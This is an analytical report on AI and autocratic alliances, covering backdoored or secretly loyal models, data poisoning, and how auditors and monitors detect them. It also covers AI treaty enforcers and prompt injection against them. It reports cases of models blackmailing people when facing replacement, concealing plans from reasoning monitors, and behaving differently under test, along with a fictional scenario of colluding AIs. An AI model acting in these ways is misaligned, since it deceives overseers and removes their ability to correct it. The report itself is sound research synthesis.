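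Later work was more hopeful. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews an experiment in which simple classifiers read the internal activity of such models and predicted when they were about to misbehave. The classifiers worked without any information about the cue and scored above 99 per cent on AUROC, which means that, given one harmful and one harmless case picked at random, they would give the harmful one a higher score more than 99 times in 100. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, though, and Lamerton and Roger consider it an open question whether the method would work on a model whose makers had trained it to deceive.

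Outsiders can also plant a backdoor by getting a small number of poisoned documents into a model's training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In these experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Researchers had expected that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the text, which would make large models hard to corrupt.

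The main backdoor in these experiments only made a model produce gibberish after a cue. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether any of the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release. They also left open whether more complex behaviour would need more documents.

This study matters less for a patron that trains the model itself, since it can put in whatever it likes, than for other forms of sharing. If several governments pool data to train a model, each may be able to corrupt it, and adding more honest data from the others does not seem to help much. A third country might also tamper with text on the public web, so that the patron unknowingly gives its client a compromised model.

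Checking a finished model for hidden behaviour is harder than checking its training data. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the family from which T-Bank made its first models, to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. They then audited these models and four variants using five ways of questioning that don't require access to the weights, and gave the auditors different amounts of advance information.

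Three groups of auditors found nothing in any of the seven models, in 3,150 answers altogether. The first knew only that a model might have a hidden aim, the second knew that the aim might be a secret loyalty, and the third also knew when the loyalty would appear. When auditors knew which politician the model favoured, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 7 to 17 per cent of answers from the four models with the most concentrated training, and in at most 3 per cent from the three in which the researchers had diluted the bad examples with harmless text. The same questions never produced a false alarm in the original Qwen models.

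A client might find this less bleak than the researchers do, because it can guess whom its patron's model would favour. If one answer in ten reveals the loyalty, 30 questions have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of revealing it at least once. If one in thirty does, the chance is 64 per cent. But two of the diluted models revealed the loyalty only once in 150 answers even when the questioner knew the politician, and the third never did. Lamerton and Roger also think a well-resourced attacker could create a more reliable loyalty than theirs.

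Anyone with the weights can also look inside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to find a hidden cue without knowing in advance the cue or the bad behaviour it triggers. Microsoft tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. On a difficult task involving insecure code, it recovered a working cue in most of six models. The scanner looks mainly for fixed cues and could miss one that depends on context, such as a political situation.

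The owner of a model may find a cue and still be unable to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models of one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a known cue. It used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features identified prompts containing the cue almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch in language, while removing others did suppress it. A client that found only the first kind might wrongly believe it could stop the behavior.

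AI agents, which run commands and use other software by themselves, need a different check. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents from Qwen 3 models with four and eight billion parameters. The agents did ordinary work correctly and, under a hidden condition, also sent the user's passwords to an outsider without mentioning it in their replies. Standard tests of ability and safety did not reveal the problem, but three other checks did.

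A monitor that inspected every command before it ran caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of the legitimate ones. The malicious commands were all identical, however, so this is little evidence that the monitor would catch others. Running the model with more randomness in its answers also exposed it, and required only the weights. The third check compared the suspect model with a clean one trained by the same recipe, but a client usually does not have a clean one.

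Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, describe almost exactly the problem a client would face. The checker has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but lacks the training data and a trustworthy model for comparison, does not know the cue that triggers the behaviour, and cannot be sure that anything is wrong. They released about 800 backdoored models so that researchers can test methods under these conditions.

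*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes backdoors closer to what a government might fear. One gives a political slant only to users who both claim to work for the federal government and ask for a policy position, so an auditor who tried either condition alone would not see it. The study also examines Qwen 2.5 and a DeepSeek model for political censorship, a behaviour that a real supplier had reason to build in.

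In nearly all this work, researchers planted the behaviour themselves and then looked for it. Most of the recent models they tested had 32 billion parameters or fewer, while Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. A state intelligence service would presumably test a model's hidden loyalty against every published detection method before giving the model away.

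### A client with its patron's open weights

Suppose a patron gives a client regime the weights of a language model. The client's interior ministry wants the model to read police reports and intercepted messages and recommend whom to watch. Because the ministry is suspicious of the patron, it copies the weights to its own servers, disconnects those servers from the internet and retrains the model on its own records.

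Once the ministry disconnects the system, the patron can no longer switch off the model, read the files or replace the version in use. Even a model with a backdoor built to send data out cannot do so. The ministry still needs chips and will eventually want a newer model, and the patron can refuse to supply either.

A model without an internet connection still reads text from outside. If it processes messages intercepted by the police, anyone whose messages they intercept can send it a cue that triggers a hidden loyalty. The situation itself might also trigger the loyalty, without a cue. Because officials act on the model's advice, a recommendation to ignore a particular colonel would do damage without a network connection.

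If the ministry retrains the model, its language and style will change, and its more obvious Chinese or Russian political views will probably weaken. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes from the experiments since *Sleeper Agents* that ordinary safety retraining does not reliably remove backdoors. A more specialised method removed them more effectively, without knowledge of the cue that triggers them, in the models where researchers tried it. If the ministry uses that method and the bad behaviour stops appearing, it will not know whether the behaviour has gone or has become harder to trigger.

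Retraining also creates a new danger, because the ministry's own engineers could use it to plant a backdoor on behalf of a minister or general who wants the ruler's job. Before retraining, only the patron could have planted one. *AI Integrity* counts insiders among the people best placed to plant a backdoor, because they already know the internal systems and where the monitoring is weak.

| Risk to the client | After disconnecting | After retraining as well |
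|---|---|---|
| The patron switches the model off or changes it | Gone | Gone |
| The patron reads the files | Gone, if the isolation is real | Gone, if the isolation is real |
| The patron withholds chips or newer versions | Remains | Remains |
| Visible political bias | Remains | Smaller |
| Backdoor with a fixed cue | Remains, but cannot send data out | Perhaps weaker |
| Hidden loyalty to the patron | Remains | Unknown |
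| Hidden loyalty to someone at home | Unlikely | Possible |

The ministry can also test the model, and a small calculation shows how much a clean result is worth. Let q be its confidence, before testing, that the model is honest. Let d be the chance that its tests would expose a hidden loyalty if there were one. If honest models always pass, the ministry's confidence after a pass should be

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − d)).

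Suppose the ministry starts out 80 per cent confident that the system has no hidden loyalty. If the system passes tests that would catch one hidden loyalty in ten, that confidence rises only to about 82 per cent, and if the tests would catch nine in ten, it rises to about 98 per cent. In the earlier example of a betrayal that could bring down the regime, a government needed to be 86 per cent sure of its partner. For the ministry to reach that level from 80 per cent, the tests would have to catch at least 35 per cent of hidden loyalties.

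The ministry can run the tests, but it cannot find out d, the probability that they would detect a hidden loyalty. Researchers can measure d for loyalties they planted themselves, but nobody has measured it for one that a state has carefully hidden. The tests are of little use to a ministry that is already nearly sure of its patron, and no available test may be good enough to reassure a deeply suspicious one.

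A more practical precaution is to check what the model does after installation. The ministry could have officials review a random sample of the cases the model recommends ignoring, or run a second model from another supplier and compare the two. Automatic checks also create work, since at the false-alarm rate in *SilentCall*, 100,000 legitimate commands a day would produce about 1,700 false alarms. If officials had to review every recommendation, the ministry would gain little from the model.

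The easiest protection is to refuse a custom version. If the patron has published the same weights for the whole world, the ministry can compare the digital fingerprints of its file and the public one to check that they match. It then benefits from the work of every researcher who examines the public model, and a hidden behaviour would have to go unnoticed by many different users. This outside scrutiny would not catch a loyalty that appears only in situations peculiar to the client's country, which few outsiders would think to test.

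### Whether a patron would do it

No public evidence shows that any government has hidden a loyalty in an AI model and given it to an ally. Governments have done the equivalent with older technology. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and sold rigged machines to governments around the world, including Iran and Latin American military juntas. The *Washington Post* and German and Swiss broadcasters revealed this in 2020, based on internal histories. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company and never bought from it.

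Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months. According to the CIA's own history, Iran then resumed buying the company's encryption machines almost at once. Suspicion protected the Soviet Union and China, which could make their own machines, but did little for countries that had to buy them. Russia's dependence on Chinese technology follows much the same pattern. The rigged machines only leaked messages, however, and a government can survive that for a long time.

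A patron also has reasons not to plant a hidden loyalty in the AI it supplies. If researchers found one in a Chinese model, customers everywhere would suspect the others, and Alibaba would lose far more than Beijing could gain from one client. A patron that wants the client's regime to survive has little use for a way to bring it down, at least until a coup offers a leader it prefers. It may also already have enough control through chips, loans and weapons, which it doesn't need to hide. These reasons are weaker for a custom military system with a single buyer, because few other people would examine it.

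An honest patron cannot easily prove that it has hidden nothing in a model. It could hand over the training data and the recipe. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, an AI monitor that read samples of the training data found poisoned examples even when they made up only 3 per cent of it, though it also flagged some harmless ones. A client with enough chips could also use the recipe to train a clean model for comparison. But developers guard their data and recipes most closely, and Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their weights without their full training data. A client that received both could trust the model more, but it could also soon build the next one without its patron.

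## Whether AI could enforce bargains between regimes that distrust each other

A client that receives an AI system from its patron has to worry about what the patron may have hidden in it. Two regimes might avoid this by building a system together and having it enforce a written agreement between them. Autocrats doubt each other's promises because no court can enforce them. If an AI could enforce them, the third premise of the argument from distrust would be false, and autocracies could rely on one another for decades without trusting one another.

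### An AI in place of a court

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Regimes have changed course because leaders died, officials had their own goals and each generation passed on its ideas imperfectly. An AI does not age, and computers can copy its goals without error and store the copies in many places. If a copy's goals may have drifted after years of work, the institution can restart the original and have it judge the copy's decisions. It can also show the evidence in different orders to several fresh copies of the original and check whether they agree.

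The claim is that this is feasible if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues are confident that goals could be stored and a dominant institution defended, but less confident that AI systems could be kept loyal to those goals. On treaties, they speculate that states with different values might agree on a compromise, design AI systems that embody it and arm those systems to enforce it, which would solve the commitment problem.

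Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how AI might enforce a constitution or a treaty. A government trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce its constitution. It then either lets the AGI run the country or builds every police and military AI to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when in doubt. The original AGI could be reloaded to check that later versions still interpret the constitution as intended. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if they could verify that all the police and military AIs in both followed it. MacAskill thinks that future advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, make this possible at least in principle.

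*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a more modest arrangement in which each state would keep its own AI agents, and they would obey orders unless an order would break a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for clauses that its plan might breach, interpret them and estimate the chance of a violation. It would refuse to act if that chance were higher than the parties had agreed to accept.

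The article lists clauses that states might want, including a ban on AI agents supporting coups against governments, whether "democratically elected or simply incumbent". An autocrat would probably value that clause most, since coups removed two thirds of the rulers in Svolik's count. The article also mentions mutual defence, so a regime might hope that a partner's drones would defend it regardless of what the partner's ruler wanted at the time.

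Without such limits, AI agents could make rulers' promises harder to believe than they are now, and make it harder for a ruler who kept his word to prove it. A human official may refuse an illegal order, leak it or fear prosecution later. An agent loyal only to its government would do none of these, and the government could deny having given the order. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machine agents carried out requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

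### The objection in four premises

The case that AI could replace trust needs all of the following to be true.

1. Engineers can build an AI that keeps faithfully to an agreed text.
2. Each side can verify that the system is the one they agreed on.
3. Each side will give it power that neither can take back.
4. Neither side will attack or cheat while they are building it.

Therefore AI can enforce bargains between regimes that distrust each other.

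### Keeping an AI to the text

Developers have struggled to control their own agents. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, leading models in tests blackmailed people or leaked sensitive information, often against direct orders, when they faced replacement by a newer version or when a change in the company's direction altered their original goal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction, so they have reason to stress such failures. But they cite documented cases from OpenAI and independent researchers.

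Training can also teach a model to conceal misbehaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In experiments that *Treaty-Following AI* cites, models that were penalised for openly planning misbehaviour learned to leave such plans out of their written reasoning. Other models have changed their behaviour when they recognised a test. An AI enforcer could therefore pass every test and still break the treaty later.

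A regime could also try to subvert the AI that monitored it. Outsiders can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in a document or web page that it reads, and an AI that searched foreign networks for violations would read much that its targets had written. *Treaty-Following AI* describes the agents that existed when it appeared as probably too brittle and unreliable, and its plan is meant for more capable ones. Better agents might be harder to trick, but a sophisticated agent loyal to its government might also search the treaty for loopholes.

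Finnveden and colleagues would reply that an AI enforcer is easier to build than a commercial AI product. It needs only human-level ability, and its goals need only be close to what its makers intended. A dominant institution could also spend years examining the enforcer, because it can forbid rival AIs and has no competitors to keep up with. But two autocracies would not be dominant if the United States were outside their agreement, and they would have to depend on a slow and careful system while their enemies used faster ones.

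Rare failures also add up over the decades that entrenchment requires. An enforcer with a 1 per cent chance of a serious error each year has a 39 per cent chance of at least one in fifty years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). One remedy is to have several copies decide separately, much as some militaries require two people to launch a nuclear weapon. If three copies each have a 1 per cent chance of error and the system acts only when two agree, the yearly risk falls to about 0.03 per cent (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³) and the fifty-year risk to about 1.5 per cent. This works only if the copies err independently, and copies with identical parameters often won't, because an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

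An AI that enforces a treaty faithfully must also decide what the text means. If an AI had been holding Mao and Khrushchev to the 1950 Sino-Soviet treaty, it would have had to decide in 1958 whether an American counterattack, after China had shelled Jinmen, was an attack on China. *Treaty-Following AI* describes AI-written arguments that judges marked anonymously at a 2025 student competition in international law. The arguments earned average to superior scores, with lower marks for legal substance than for organisation. In another test, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary law but had not used it to reach their answers. A government would learn little from such a model's explanation about how it had reached its decision.

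When a treaty clause is ambiguous, each government will want its agents to choose the reading that suits it, as its lawyers do. The two sets of agents could then accuse each other of violations while both followed the treaty as they read it. A government could also tamper with the evidence by filling the internet with false records of its partner's conduct, since under treaty law interpreters must consider how the parties have applied a treaty since signing it. Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, has published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models, and in one set of tests chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. The parties could restrict their agents to an authenticated archive, but they would have to agree on who kept it.

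### Checking what the other side is running

Scher and colleagues describe how two powers that distrust each other could verify an agreement on AI. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the banned level.

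Governments would find the chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and spying. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of the monitoring, but engineers still have to develop them. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could undermine it. They also say the political will to adopt it does not exist.

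Such a system measures how much computing a country does, but an enforcer's partners need to know what its AI will do. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (a piece of text), so retraining a trillion-parameter model on ten million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations (6 × 10¹² × 10⁷), less than a hundredth of the lower limit. A government might therefore teach its agents to ignore one clause of a treaty without coming near any monitored threshold.

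| What each side must know | How it could check | What was available in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI chips are | Supply records, electricity use, inspections | Known methods, though smuggled chips are hard to trace |
| Whether the chips are training a new model | Inspectors on site, later devices on the chips | Inspectors, if governments admit them |
| Which model a computer is running | Comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the agreed one | Works on a computer that both sides can open, but not across a foreign army |
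| What the model will do | Testing it and examining its parameters | No reliable method |

MacAskill's condition covers every police and military AI in both countries. Generals would have to let foreigners examine the computers in their drones, and arms control has often failed because inspections reveal secrets. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents with built-in limits would reduce the need for inspections. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the limits were there, and the article leaves open how. Governments could publish the treaty and the agents' standing instructions, but this would not prove that the agents in use had received them.

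A hidden loyalty would be easier to find in a jointly built system than in one supplied by a patron, because both partners would have the training data and the training method, which suppliers usually keep to themselves. But building the system together would also give both partners the opportunity to plant such a loyalty.

### Giving up the off switch

Even if both regimes are satisfied with the system, it can bind them only if neither can switch it off when it refuses an order. The agents in *Treaty-Following AI* would not meet this condition because, according to the article, states would keep the ability to halt them at any moment. A ruler who decided to break the treaty could stop his agents and use others. While running, the treaty-following agents would still prevent officials from breaking the treaty without his knowledge, and the other regime would have some warning if it could see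 that he had stopped them.

The partners could instead build a system that they can turn off only together. Neither could then leave the bargain on its own, but each would need the other's consent to repair a fault that harmed only itself. Mao rejected similar terms for a submarine fleet shared with the Soviet Union.

A regime that expects to fall soon needs less confidence in such a system before accepting it. Suppose that a faithful enforcer would cut a regime's yearly chance of failure to 1 per cent, and that an unfaithful one would certainly bring the regime down. With a faithful enforcer, the regime would have a 90.4 per cent chance of surviving ten years. Without an enforcer, at Geddes and colleagues' average failure rates, a military regime has a 24.8 per cent chance and a monarchy 81.7 per cent. The military regime should therefore accept the enforcer if it is about 27 per cent sure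 that the enforcer is faithful, while the monarchy should want to be about 90 per cent sure. The weakest regimes would be the most willing to take the risk, but they have the least to offer a partner. China's Communist Party, in power since 1949, presumably sees its risks more as the monarchy does.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that a group could first aim for a few decades of stability, then extend them as its members learned what they wanted and how to build it. They also think AI could speed up events so much that rulers would need new safeguards to keep power even during their own lifetimes. A ruler who feared losing power might accept terms he would refuse today. But either partner could still escape a limited system, so in its early years the partnership would depend on the same incentives as any other.

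AI could also help regimes cooperate without enforcing anything. In the repeated game described earlier, with a temptation of 20 and the same weight on the future, cooperation survives only if the victim discovers a betrayal within a year. An AI that searched satellite pictures, customs data and intercepted messages could help the victim discover it sooner. Each government could run its own AI and keep the power to switch it off. Faster discovery would make some bargains possible that are now too risky, though it would not help a regime that a single betrayal would destroy.

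### The years before the system works

Two rulers who want an AI to make their promises believable have to build it first, and until it is built, they can rely only on ordinary promises. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever builds AGI first would choose what it obeys. If progress then accelerated enough, the builder might gain a decisive military advantage. The note calls this speculative but takes it seriously, and it warns that excluded countries might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack.

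The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 why such a shift in power can lead to war. A state that expects to be much weaker next year may attack now, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit the advantage later. Forethought recommends giving outsiders large benefits and credible reassurance that their sovereignty is safe. The builder can offer benefits, but the reassurance is a promise about how it will behave once nobody can resist it, which is the kind of promise the enforcer was supposed to make credible.

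Cheating may be more likely than an attack. Each partner would have a reason to keep a second AI project in reserve in case the joint one failed or the other partner cheated. A partner that discovered the other's reserve project could not tell whether it was a precaution or a betrayal. The partner that was behind would also worry that the other would stop sharing once its lead was large enough.

Governments have often let such moments pass. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear sites in 1969 but did not strike them. But nuclear weapons gave neither country a way to rule its rival permanently. A ruler who believed AGI would give him that power would have more reason to risk an attack.

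### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In one, the United States and China have filled their arsenals with AI-designed weapons and are close to war. With help from their AI systems, they negotiate a peace and agree to create a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Consensus-1 is to run on chips that reveal any tampering. But by then neither government controls its own AI. The two systems have made a bargain with each other, and Consensus-1 serves a mixture of their goals. It eventually kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

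The scenario is fiction, and this ending assumes that both countries have lost control of their AI systems. Suppose instead that both systems are honest. Each ruler still has to trust that

- his own engineers and AI advisers have understood the design,
- the factories have made the chips as agreed,
- nobody has hidden a loyalty in the model during training,
- every computer in the other country runs the agreed model,
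- the other side has kept no older systems in reserve.

If he is 90 per cent sure of each and they are independent, he is 59 per cent sure of all five (0.9⁵). A ruler in the earlier example had to be 86 per cent sure of his partner when a betrayal could bring down his regime. To be that sure of all five, he would have to be about 97 per cent sure of each.

Most of these doubts are about the partner, but the first is about the ruler's own side. No ruler can judge the system's design himself, so he would have to rely on his engineers and on AI that he might understand no better. Consensus-1 would require him to trust his own experts instead of a foreign government's promises, and a nervous autocrat already suspects many of those experts.

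### When every party is an autocracy

Most of these proposals concern great powers in general or the United States and China. Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies to run the first AGI project and is reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power in it. Being excluded might drive autocracies together, but a bargain among them would work differently from one that included a democracy.

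Verification would be harder between autocracies. In an agreement with the United States, China could learn a good deal from American newspapers, company filings and congressional hearings. Outsiders know about many failures of American models because their developers and independent researchers published the evidence. Chinese or Russian laboratories may have had similar failures that outsiders haven't heard of. Scher and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers, who would risk prison or worse in both countries. An autocrat may not know the truth himself. In the 2010s, officials in several Chinese cities tampered with air-quality monitors to mislead their superiors. And when Russia buys chips through intermediaries, the records are deliberately false.

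China also has far more chips and much better models than any other autocracy, so an AI that it built "jointly" with Russia or Iran would in practice be largely Chinese. Russia would need its own experts and AI systems to check that AI for loyalty to China, but some of Russia's models are retrained versions of Qwen, which is itself Chinese.

An autocrat could agree to all this faster than a president who needs the consent of a legislature. But the ban on helping coups would divide his regime. An AI that protected incumbents would have had to protect Khrushchev from the colleagues who removed him. A personalist ruler would welcome such protection against his elite, but politburo members would have reason to refuse it because they would lose their only means of dismissing a leader. The party regimes that look like the most credible partners may therefore be the least willing to sign.

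The text would also have to define who counts as the government. If an AI had been enforcing the Shah's anti-Soviet alliance when Iran's revolutionaries overthrew him, it would have had to either fight the new government on behalf of the old one or accept the new government and let Iran leave. A rule that required it to fight would give each regime a permanent foreign guarantee against its own people. A ruler might want that guarantee for himself, but extending it to a neighbour would mean committing his own forces to fight in the neighbour's revolutions, the kind of entrapment that allies have long feared.

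An AI also needs written terms to enforce, and autocrats often leave their most sensitive bargains unwritten. A ruler who wants to be able to abandon a partner will not sign an agreement that prevents it. To use an AI enforcer, the Gulf monarchies would have to write down what they promised each other about dissidents, and China would have to specify when it would rescue a client regime.

Autocracies acting alone would not meet Finnveden and colleagues' condition that a large majority of the world's powers take part. The United States and its allies would be outside the agreement, and they would have strong AI of their own and good reason to sabotage an enforcement system built to keep dictators in power. The system might protect its members from one another, but an enemy who corrupted it could harm all of them at once.

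## Entrenchment that needs no trust

A regime may gain from a neighbour's hostility, or buy what it needs from a government it distrusts. It may even stay in power alone, with a copy of somebody else's AI model. These possibilities challenge the first premise of the argument from distrust, that lasting collective entrenchment requires regimes to rely on one another for decades. If two autocracies can keep each other in power without promising anything, they have no use for an AI enforcer.

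### Orwell's three superstates

In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), three totalitarian states, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, rule most of the world and are always at war. A banned book within the novel explains why the war never ends. The armies fight only over disputed areas around the equator and the Pole, and no state invades another's own territory. All three have atomic bombs, which they used on a large scale in the 1950s. Their rulers then saw that a few more bombs would end organised society and their own power with it, so they stopped, without making an agreement or even hinting at one.

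The war in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* helps all three governments. It uses up goods that might otherwise make people comfortable, and it keeps them fearing and hating foreigners they never meet. Because no state can conquer another, the rulers can deny obvious facts as long as they feed most of their people and match their rivals' rather primitive weapons. While the conflict lasts, Orwell writes, the three states "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn". The enemies cooperate tacitly, since each government benefits from the others' survival and none has promised anything.

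In a February 2021 Econlib post on these passages, Bryan Caplan thought the nuclear truce was probably the least plausible part of the scenario. Leaders fanatical enough to start a nuclear war would have to become calm enough to stop it a few bombs short of ruin. Their colleagues would probably denounce the first one who suggested a truce as a traitor. Even if they listened, they would object that the enemy would see weakness, impose harsh terms and soon break the agreement. Caplan adds that stopping a few bombs short of ruin is not a focal point, meaning an outcome both sides would naturally settle on without discussing it.

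Orwell's rulers would have needed some trust to begin their truce, though they need none to continue it. Real nuclear powers have had an easier task, because no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and "never" is a much clearer focal point than "a few more".

Caplan also disagrees with Orwell about how the war keeps rulers in power. He thinks it does so by making their subjects fear vicious foreign enemies, and rejects the idea that it does so by keeping them poor and stupefied. In a later Econlib post (2021), he writes that Orwell should have explained war by nationalist emotion instead of economics. If Caplan is right, the arrangement is less stable than it looks. Rulers who only wanted to burn surplus goods could choose how much to fight, but rulers who depend on hatred have to raise each generation, including their own successors, to want victory. One of Caplan's readers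 noticed a related puzzle in the novel, where the Party aims to conquer the whole earth although it would gain nothing by doing so.

The truce would also end if one state found a way to win. The Party's scientists are trying to find out how to kill several hundred million people in a few seconds without warning. If they succeeded, the temptation to betray the others (T in the repeated game) would become enormous. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody found such a weapon or miscalculated, the truce would have a 55 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, roughly as long as it has lasted in the novel, but only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century.

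The war between Iran and Iraq is probably the closest real case. Iraq invaded in September 1980, and the fighting lasted until August 1988, killed hundreds of thousands of people and left the border about where it had been. Iran's clerics used the war to crush their rivals at home. Both regimes survived because neither could win, not because either held back for the other's sake. Iran fought on after driving the Iraqis out in 1982 because Ayatollah Khomeini wanted to topple Saddam Hussein. The war also left Saddam with debts that helped push him into invading Kuwait in 1990, which started the long conflict with the United States that ended his rule in 2003.

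Caplan thinks the point about invincible states holds better for nuclear powers. Nobody invades them, he writes, so the Kim family can ignore world opinion however backward North Korea becomes, and he finds it surprising that more governments have not built the bomb. A ruler with nuclear weapons and a plausible foreign enemy gets much of what Orwell's war provides without fighting one. But the weapons don't protect him from his own side. The Soviet Union had thousands of them when Khrushchev's colleagues removed him, and far more when the regime fell in 1991.

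### Exchange paid for as it goes

Autocracies help one another through trade much more often than through convenient hostility. Trade needs little trust if the goods move in small amounts and each side can stop when the other does not pay.

Suppose two governments send each other monthly shipments that cost the sender 6 and are worth 10 to the receiver, so each gains 4 a month. A government that takes a shipment and sends nothing gains 10 once and then loses the trade. In the repeated-game condition, R is 4, T is 10 and P is 0, so the exchange continues if w, now the weight on next month instead of next year, is at least 6/10. Even if both governments thought the other regime had a one-in-three chance of falling each month, they would keep sending their shipments. If one government instead delivered five years' worth of goods in advance, the other could save 360 by sending nothing back, and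 it would have no next shipment to lose.

Bowman, Dezenski and Montgomery (2026) counted 616 instances of security cooperation among Russia, China, Iran and North Korea from 2019 through 2025 in *Axis of Aggressors*, about one every four days. They included weapons development, arms transfers, exercises and deployments, intelligence sharing, and military exchanges. They work for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that takes a hard line on all four countries and wants the United States to spend far more on defence. According to Ámbito's *Un nuevo eje de maldad amenaza el orden mundial*, a Spanish version of a briefing in *The Economist*, the number rose sharply after 2022.

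This kind of total counts a visiting delegation the same as a shipload of missiles, and it depends on what the researchers decide to include. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington institute, has published two counts of military exercises that don't match. One, which the Lowy Institute in Sydney cites, includes 96 exercises since 2003 that involved at least two of the four countries. The other, *China-Russia Joint Military Exercises*, lists at least 113 between China and Russia alone. Both still indicate regular contact, and the first shows that exercises were about three times as frequent after 2021.

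The direction of the arms trade is more informative than the number of contacts. Russia used to supply weapons to China, Iran and North Korea, but CSIS's *CRINK in 10 Charts* finds that it has become a net importer of arms from them, chiefly because it needed North Korean shells and Iranian drones in Ukraine. That need made two poor and isolated regimes valuable to Russia. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Russian engineers also made North Korea's KN-23 missiles more accurate after the first ones fired at Ukraine often missed or blew up in the air, and probably passed the improvements back to Pyongyang.

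### The drone that four countries helped to build

Russia's Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone first used in 2026, shows how much four governments can produce together without relying on one another for long. Its history starts with Iran's propeller-driven Shahed, which Russia first received in August 2022. About three months later, according to Bondar's CSIS study of the drone (2026), Russian officials went to Iran to complete a $1.75 billion deal for the right to make the Shahed at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan.

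At first Iran sent the drone parts and the Russians assembled them at Alabuga. In 2023 a second factory, in Izhevsk, started replacing the Iranian components, mostly because Russia wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers. The Izhevsk engineers swapped the Iranian engine for either of two Chinese copies of the same German design, so that losing one supplier would not stop production. They also put in a Russian satellite receiver, flight controller and warhead. Alabuga's engineers kept adapting the drone as well, sometimes by taping new electronics to the outside to see what worked.

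The Geran-4 itself has parts from many countries.

| Part of the Geran-4 | Where it came from | Can the supplier still withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original design of the family | Iran | No, Russia has the plans |
| Jet engine | China, later a Russian equivalent | Not if the Russian engine works |
| Anti-jamming antenna | Mostly Chinese components | Yes |
| Warhead and optical navigation | Russia | Does not apply |
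| Other electronics | China, the United States, Europe, Japan, Taiwan | Western governments already try to |
| Factory labour | Russia and, reportedly, North Korea | Yes |

Most of this information comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which takes apart drones that crash or fail to explode. Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone* reports that most of the Geran-4 parts the service identified were Chinese, including the engine. In October 2026 the service said that a newer version had a Russian engine made at Alabuga, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Geran-4* (2026). CSIS mentions reports of up to 12,000 North Korean workers and engineers, while *The Economist* gives a figure of up to 25,000.

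"Jointly produced" therefore overstates the cooperation. No two governments own the factory together, and Russia decides what goes into the drone. IntelliNews' *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* cites the defence analyst Shahryar Pasandideh, who considers the drone a separate Russian branch of an Iranian family, with little in common with Iran's own jet-powered Shaheds.

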